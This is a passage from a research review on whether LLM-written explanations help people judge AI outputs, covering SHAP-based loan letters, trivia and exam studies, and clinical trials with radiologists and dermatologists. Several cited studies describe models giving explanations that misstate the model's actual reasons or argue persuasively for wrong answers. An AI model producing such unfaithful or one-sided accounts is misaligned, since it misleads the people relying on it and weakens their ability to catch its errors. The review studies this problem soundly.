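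The comparison overstates the workflow's advantage, because the LLM without it had no way to know about the 0.2 gap or the evidence numbers. It mainly shows that GPT-5.6 Sol reliably follows a procedure when given one. Dou and Cao acknowledge that their rules test whether a diagnosis is consistent with the evidence, not whether it is correct in business terms. The software also checks that the SHAP values add up to the model's output, but they would still add up if the software had swapped the values of two factors.

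### Checking the text against the figures

Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks that would have blocked Phi-2's paragraph. Every factor in the text must be among those supplied, its direction must match the computed one, and the factor with the largest effect must appear. If the text fails a check, the lender sends a fixed template instead.

These checks suit Regulation B, the US rule that a lender's refusal letter must give its actual reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) cites official commentary that also forbids leaving out a principal reason, so a letter can break the rules by omitting a factor as well as by inventing one.

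Software has to find the claims in free text before it can run such checks. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave each text to a separate LLM without access to the SHAP values, which listed the value, direction and rank the text gave for each factor. Ordinary code then compared the list with the correct figures. The researchers inspected 100 of these lists and found 94 entirely correct. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a similar comparison to send corrections back to the LLM that wrote the text.

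Asking an LLM for a general rating of the text is riskier. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), LLM judges rated explanations with a chart higher than text-only ones on all eight dimensions tested. Coverage scores are also not enough on their own. The clinical texts in *NEURON* (2026) covered about 94% of the SHAP total, but a text can mention every important factor and still reverse the direction of a factor's effect.

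Causal claims need a separate rule, because a SHAP value describes a factor's effect on the score and not its effect in the world. A lender could sort sentences by the evidence they require:

| Sentence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Renting raised your risk score." | A positive SHAP value |
| "You would have been approved for a smaller loan." | Another run of the credit model |
| "Renting makes people less likely to repay." | A study of borrowers |

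Software that has only the SHAP values should allow the first sentence and reject the other two. GPT-4o mini broke this rule when it generated text for employees stating that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment", which the SHAP values did not support.

### Do readers understand the charts better?

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts produced by methods such as SHAP and LIME, once alone and once with text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

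The researchers used expert-written explanations to choose the prompt and the LLM, but participants never saw them. The study therefore can't show whether people find the LLM's explanations as good as an expert's.

Half of the participants first saw the charts with text, and the other half first saw the charts alone. In a comparison of only these first rounds, the gain in understanding was almost the same, but the gain in trust fell to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. This comparison is less precise, so it doesn't rule out an effect on trust.

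A bigger problem is that the study measured only how well people felt they understood. The largest gain was for a heat map of a faulty circuit board, which came with about 200 words of text. Reading that much normally takes most of a minute, but the median participant spent 15 seconds on the page, including the time to give both ratings. Many people must have skimmed or skipped the text. In an earlier trial with 63 people and text written by GPT-4o, participants spent about twice as long on pages with text as on those without, and the gains were slightly larger.

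The prompt also told the LLM to explain how the chart helps users and to include any improvements in accuracy. The circuit-board text reported that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, a reason for trust that doesn't come from the chart. The gains remained when Truss and colleagues excluded the charts whose texts contained performance figures, but the remaining texts had the same encouraging framing.

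A text with reversed signs might have received the same ratings. To find out whether these explanations help, researchers would have to ask questions with right answers or count how often people catch the model's mistakes.

### Should the language model make the decision too?

Unlike an LLM, a credit model has a fixed list of factors to report. Having the credit model compute the score and the LLM write only the letter also limits the LLM's mistakes to the letter. If the LLM writes a false sentence, the score doesn't change, and the lender can use the computed reasons to correct the letter.

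A lender that lets an LLM decide loses both advantages. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) tested LLMs as classifiers of financial data and compared the direction of effect each model reported for each factor with the direction shown by that model's SHAP values. For Gemma-2-9B, a small model, the two agreed 50% of the time, about the same as guessing, and 57% when the researchers also asked for a rationale.

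An LLM that sees the risk score also gives a poor second opinion on it. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) gave four LLMs identical evidence about cryptocurrency transactions, with a risk score of either 0.10 or 0.90. On 24 real transactions, all four models' verdicts always followed the score. They had been instructed to match it, but Llama 70B also followed the score when the prompt described it as an uncertain estimate. A bank that wants an independent check should have the LLM judge the evidence before seeing the score.

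Separating the jobs is therefore the better choice for regulated decisions, but the LLM's fluent text can hide weaknesses in the figures it describes. Pratama and Tseng found that tiny changes to an application moved their model's prediction by almost eight percentage points on average, and that its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Nothing in Phi-2's paragraph alerted the loan officer to either problem, or to the fact that SHAP and LIME might rank the reasons differently.

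A plausible falsehood can also hide a fault in the predictive model, because the first sign of a fault may be a factor that counts in an unexpected direction. In the German credit data, a "critical" credit history counted in applicants' favour. A loan officer who saw that in a table would probably ask why. If an LLM rewrites it as a reason for refusal, the letter is false and the credit model appears sensible. When a text fails the direction check, the lender should therefore examine the credit model as well as correct the letter.

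## Do explanations help people judge AI answers?

A doctor who reads the advice to stop verapamil has to decide whether to accept it. Researchers test whether an explanation helps with this decision by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. There are four possible outcomes:

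| | The AI's answer is right | The AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Let $r$ be the share of right answers that people accept and $m$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. If a share $p$ of the AI's answers is right, the share of correct judgements is

$$p\,r + (1-p)(1-m)$$

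Overall agreement between readers and a model is a poor measure of whether explanations work, because it can rise while readers' judgements get worse. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a reader accepts 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The reader agrees with the model 84% of the time and judges 88% of its answers correctly. If a persuasive explanation led the reader to accept every answer, agreement would rise to 100%, but correct judgements would fall to 80%.

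Trust ratings can also mislead. *Is That Clear?*, a November 2026 paper on how chatbots should ask users for clarification, cites earlier experiments in which people's reliance on a system changed but their reported trust didn't. It also notes that making people stop and think can reduce over-reliance, even though they like it less.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions each, with two possible answers per question. One asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half the questions wrongly. Its responses included a paragraph arguing for the answer, three links to sources, both, or neither. The last two columns of the table are derived from the first two.

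| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall agreement | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 72.7% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 51.5% |

Explanations led people to accept more right answers and, to a smaller extent, more wrong ones. Links reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by ten points. People agreed least often with responses that had only links, but those responses also led to the highest share of correct final answers, so a developer who judged the designs by agreement would have rejected the best one.

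People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Theta's errors therefore often matched what people already believed.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and links were opened in only 26% of the cases that had any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so part of this gap may be due to more careful people clicking more. Even those who clicked accepted most of the wrong answers. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which made them better than the links many chatbots provide.

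Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, give roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by accident, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. But if contradictions do make people less likely to accept wrong answers, a model that learns to avoid them without becoming more accurate will remove one of the few warning signs a lay reader can notice.

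### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. The participants had studied these subjects but probably couldn't solve the problems, so they had to depend on whatever came with the answer. They received three dollars plus 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

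The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. The first group saw only R1's answer. The second also saw R1's full chain of thought, and the third saw a summary of it written by GPT-4o mini. The fourth got a justification arguing that the answer was right, and the fifth got arguments both for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the justifications and the two-sided arguments after R1 had answered.

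The paper reports the share of right answers that people accepted, which it calls recall, and the share of judgements that were correct, which it calls accuracy. Half of the answers were right, so the share of wrong answers accepted is

$$m = 1 + \text{recall} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

For the answer-only group this is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | "False trust" |
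|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Chain of thought | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of it | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided justification | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The last column shows false trust, the researchers' own measure, which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In this experiment, it is roughly $m/(m+r)$. It was highest for the group that saw no explanation. Showing the chain of thought hardly changed how many wrong answers people accepted, but it raised the number of right answers they accepted, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted.

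Palod and colleagues' own figures show less false trust with chains of thought and one-sided justifications than with the answer alone, but they write that both significantly increased it. They attribute the answer-only group's poor score to its limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to the groups at random, so the other groups should have known about as little.

The claim is better supported if it means that people accepted more wrong answers, but that evidence is weak too. Each group judged only 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce the difference between 58% with a one-sided justification and 53% with the answer alone. For the chain of thought, even the direction is unclear, because another table in the paper gives 54.2% for the answer alone and 54.0% with the chain of thought. That table's figures differ slightly from the derived ones, but the differences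 don't change which formats rank best and worst.

The effect of the two-sided format is also uncertain. It lowered the acceptance of wrong answers from 53% to 47%, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 7, and would be wider if it accounted for each person judging several answers. The main text reports no significance tests. The clearest effect in the study is that people who saw the chain of thought accepted right answers more often than those who saw only the answer, by 15 percentage points.

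Arguments for and against an answer are still worth testing, because a reader who can't check the answer can at least compare them. A one-sided justification shows only how well a model can defend the answer, and models can defend wrong answers very well. But a clever argument against a right answer may talk people out of it. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the chain of thought. When participants said they already knew the solution, they judged 61.5% of answers correctly with arguments on both sides and 80.0% with the answer alone, though these subgroups are small.

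Arguments on both sides lead people to reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. In the experiment, people judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either format because half of the answers were wrong. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from a model that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 73% of its answers correctly with the chain of thought and 66% with arguments on both sides. The two-sided format would be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, which may well be true for a dangerous prescription but probably isn't for a homework problem.

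In this study, participants' impressions of an explanation were a poor guide to whether it reflected the AI's reasoning or helped them judge the answer. They found 83% of the one-sided justifications helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the chains of thought. But R1 hadn't written the justifications, so they could match its reasoning only by coincidence. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were right, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

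### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

Explanations helped much more in an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty science and engineering students were given ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. Each student saw its answers, either alone or with one kind of support, before choosing their own.

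| What students saw | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions corrected | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Anyone who accepted every prediction would have scored 60%, and only the group with the model's explanations beat that. This group accepted more of the right predictions and corrected more of the wrong ones, which is what a good explanation should help people do. It still left more than half of the wrong ones uncorrected.

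The accuracy result is more reliable than the correction result. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The correction rate is also an imperfect measure of over-reliance, because a student can reject a wrong prediction and still pick another wrong option.

The same team had tried explanations on visual puzzles, in which people choose the panel missing from a grid of shapes. Twenty-seven students answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence didn't change after the prediction but rose after the explanation.

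In a second puzzle experiment, with 100 students, no kind of support helped students significantly more than the prediction alone. Students who read explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16.2% of its wrong predictions, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities from a specialised puzzle-solving model, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

An LSAT question contains the whole argument in words, so if an explanation claims that a conclusion doesn't follow, the student can reread the passage and check. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture, and Claude had such trouble counting shapes that the researchers sometimes put the counts in its prompt. Checking a chain of thought about an entrance-exam physics problem requires knowledge of physics that Palod and colleagues' participants mostly lacked. The LSAT result fits well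 with Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's argument that explanations rarely help people and AI systems do better together than either would alone, and that explanations are useful mainly when they let people verify the answer.

Checkability may not be the only reason. The LSAT participants were university students rather than high-school graduates, and ChatGPT-5 may have written clearer explanations than the older models in the other experiments. The tasks also differed: in one, people chose an answer, and in the other, they judged whether a given answer was right. To isolate the effect of checkability, researchers would have to keep the model and participants the same and vary only whether people can see what they need to check the answer.

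### Putting the evidence on the screen

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 lay people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The system had judged half of the claims wrongly. Everyone saw the verdict and a figure for the system's certainty, and could easily check the verdict by opening two evidence documents in the same window. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain, and the rest got no explanation. The experiment is also a chapter in Sun's thesis.

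In one experiment, people used 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its incorrect ones. The explanations did not significantly change either figure. People used 39.5% of the incorrect verdicts with an explanation of the verdict and 35.5% without one, but the experiment could have been too small to detect a real increase of a few points.

The evidence got far more attention than Kim and colleagues' links did. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Explanations partly replaced this reading, since 83% of the documents-only group opened both documents every time, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups with explanations. That could be harmless if the explanation summarises the documents correctly. But one explanation of uncertainty quoted a sentence denying that a professor had made a claim about windmills, and presented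 the whole sentence as evidence against the claim and a fragment of it as evidence for the claim.

Every group had the documents, so the study had no comparison that could show whether visible evidence kept the acceptance of wrong verdicts down to 35.7%. Participants could also choose to "do more research" instead of using a verdict, which had no downside for them, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer.

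Warren and colleagues report that people who trusted the system more followed it more often (a correlation of 0.425 across all participants), but they also report a negative correlation within each of the three groups. Both could be true only if the groups differed greatly in trust and in how often they followed the system. The researchers found no such differences, so at least one of these results is probably a mistake.

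Changing the chain of thought itself can also make checking easier. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompts a model to divide its reasoning into self-contained steps, each with a goal, its premises and a partial result. The user can click on a premise to see which earlier steps it depends on. If the user corrects a wrong step, the model keeps the steps before it and continues from the correction. The method solved maths problems about as well as ordinary chain of thought, and users rated it as more useful and easier to use. The design makes sense, but such ratings also favoured the one-sided justifications, so they can't replace counting the errors that people catch.

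### Do explanations help doctors?

Specialists can check more of an explanation than lay people can, but they don't always catch a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions came without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would have helped the radiologists catch the errors.

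Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the best test so far of different explanation formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 published patient cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short argument for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

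The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a single diagnosis. Neither of the other formats was significantly better than no AI.

Spitzer and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with a single diagnosis. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% for the first diagnosis when it gave a list. The step-by-step group had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. That comparison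 leaves out many of the cases where the advice mattered most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

The list of diagnoses did worst when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether its explanation was correct. The list included alternatives, which might encourage doubt, but it gave only arguments for each diagnosis. It left out the counterarguments that, in two-sided arguments, might help people reject an answer. The rates are only roughly comparable across formats because GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases in each one.

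### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied citations by asking 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, the physicians saw an answer from a retrieval system called CORA and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then gave their final answer.

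Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The system corrected 110 wrong answers, but physicians also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. To see how they used the advice, the researchers looked only at cases in which it could change the outcome:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to CORA's right answer}}{\text{cases with physician wrong, CORA right}} = \frac{110}{171} = 64.3\%$$

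$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{own right answers kept}}{\text{cases with physician right, CORA wrong}} = \frac{31}{48} = 64.6\%$$

These rates varied widely with how the physicians rated the citations, although they look balanced overall. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, the physician switched in 76.9% of cases if at least one passage seemed supportive, and in 34.0% if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, the physician kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one passage seemed supportive, and in 23 of 25 if none did.

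A passage can be genuine and relevant and still not show that the answer is correct. In the verapamil case, a doctor who opened a guideline would find that it does warn against the drug in heart failure, but the guideline couldn't show that the patient had no other reason to take verapamil. A made-up guideline might do less harm here, because a doctor who looked for it would find nothing.

The experiment doesn't prove that the citations made the physicians defer to CORA. They rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so physicians already persuaded by it may have rated the passages more generously. The worrying rate comes from only 23 decisions. Everyone answered first alone and then with CORA, so some of the overall improvement may come from a second look at the question. Chanda and colleagues propose a better experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support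 them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages at all.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several other trials that compared doctors who use a model with doctors who don't, without separating the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. In a 2025 randomised trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. A 2026 trial found that AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians with AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial, as they should have if explanations reliably helped them accept good advice and reject bad advice. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

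### From exam questions to real decisions

The clearest evidence about explanation formats comes from experiments with lay people and students on trivia, exam problems and puzzles. Researchers often chose questions that participants wouldn't know the answers to, and made 40% to 50% of the AI's answers wrong. This gave them enough errors to study, but people may stop checking a model that is nearly always right. The rates at which participants accepted wrong answers therefore can't predict how often a doctor or loan officer will do so at work.

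The experiments with doctors are closer to practice, but still not very close. Spitzer and colleagues used real patient cases, but the radiologists were given short descriptions with a scan and could not examine the patients. Chanda and colleagues used exam questions, told physicians not to consult other sources, and hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks that CORA cited. A doctor in a clinic could telephone the prescriber about the verapamil, which might matter more than any explanation. The LSAT experiment is the closest to legal work, but its participants were science students, and a lawyer checking a draft brief has to find the relevant cases as well as follow the argument.

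Reviews of research on clinicians find mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 57 studies, 11 of which reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Three of those 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, especially when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* concludes that more experienced clinicians tend to trust AI less, which makes sense if they need it less. But individual clinicians often couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong, and explanations didn't consistently help them do so.

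Specialists' time is expensive, so some researchers have asked whether language models could take their place in these experiments. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, repeated five human studies with 14 models as the participants. They cared only about whether the models ranked the explanation formats in the same order as people had. If $\epsilon_i$ is the amount by which a model's average score for format $i$ differs from the human average $\mu_i$, the order is sure to survive when

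$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

A model's estimates for different explanation formats can be inaccurate and still rank the formats correctly, provided that the formats differ by more than the errors do. In a repeat of a study with 70 healthcare professionals, 12 of the 14 models tended towards the human ranking, but the evidence was clear for only five. Using models this way may help researchers discard poor formats before they recruit participants. It is much less suited to choosing between formats that differ by six percentage points, such as the answer alone and the arguments for and against it, because a small error in the model could reverse their order.
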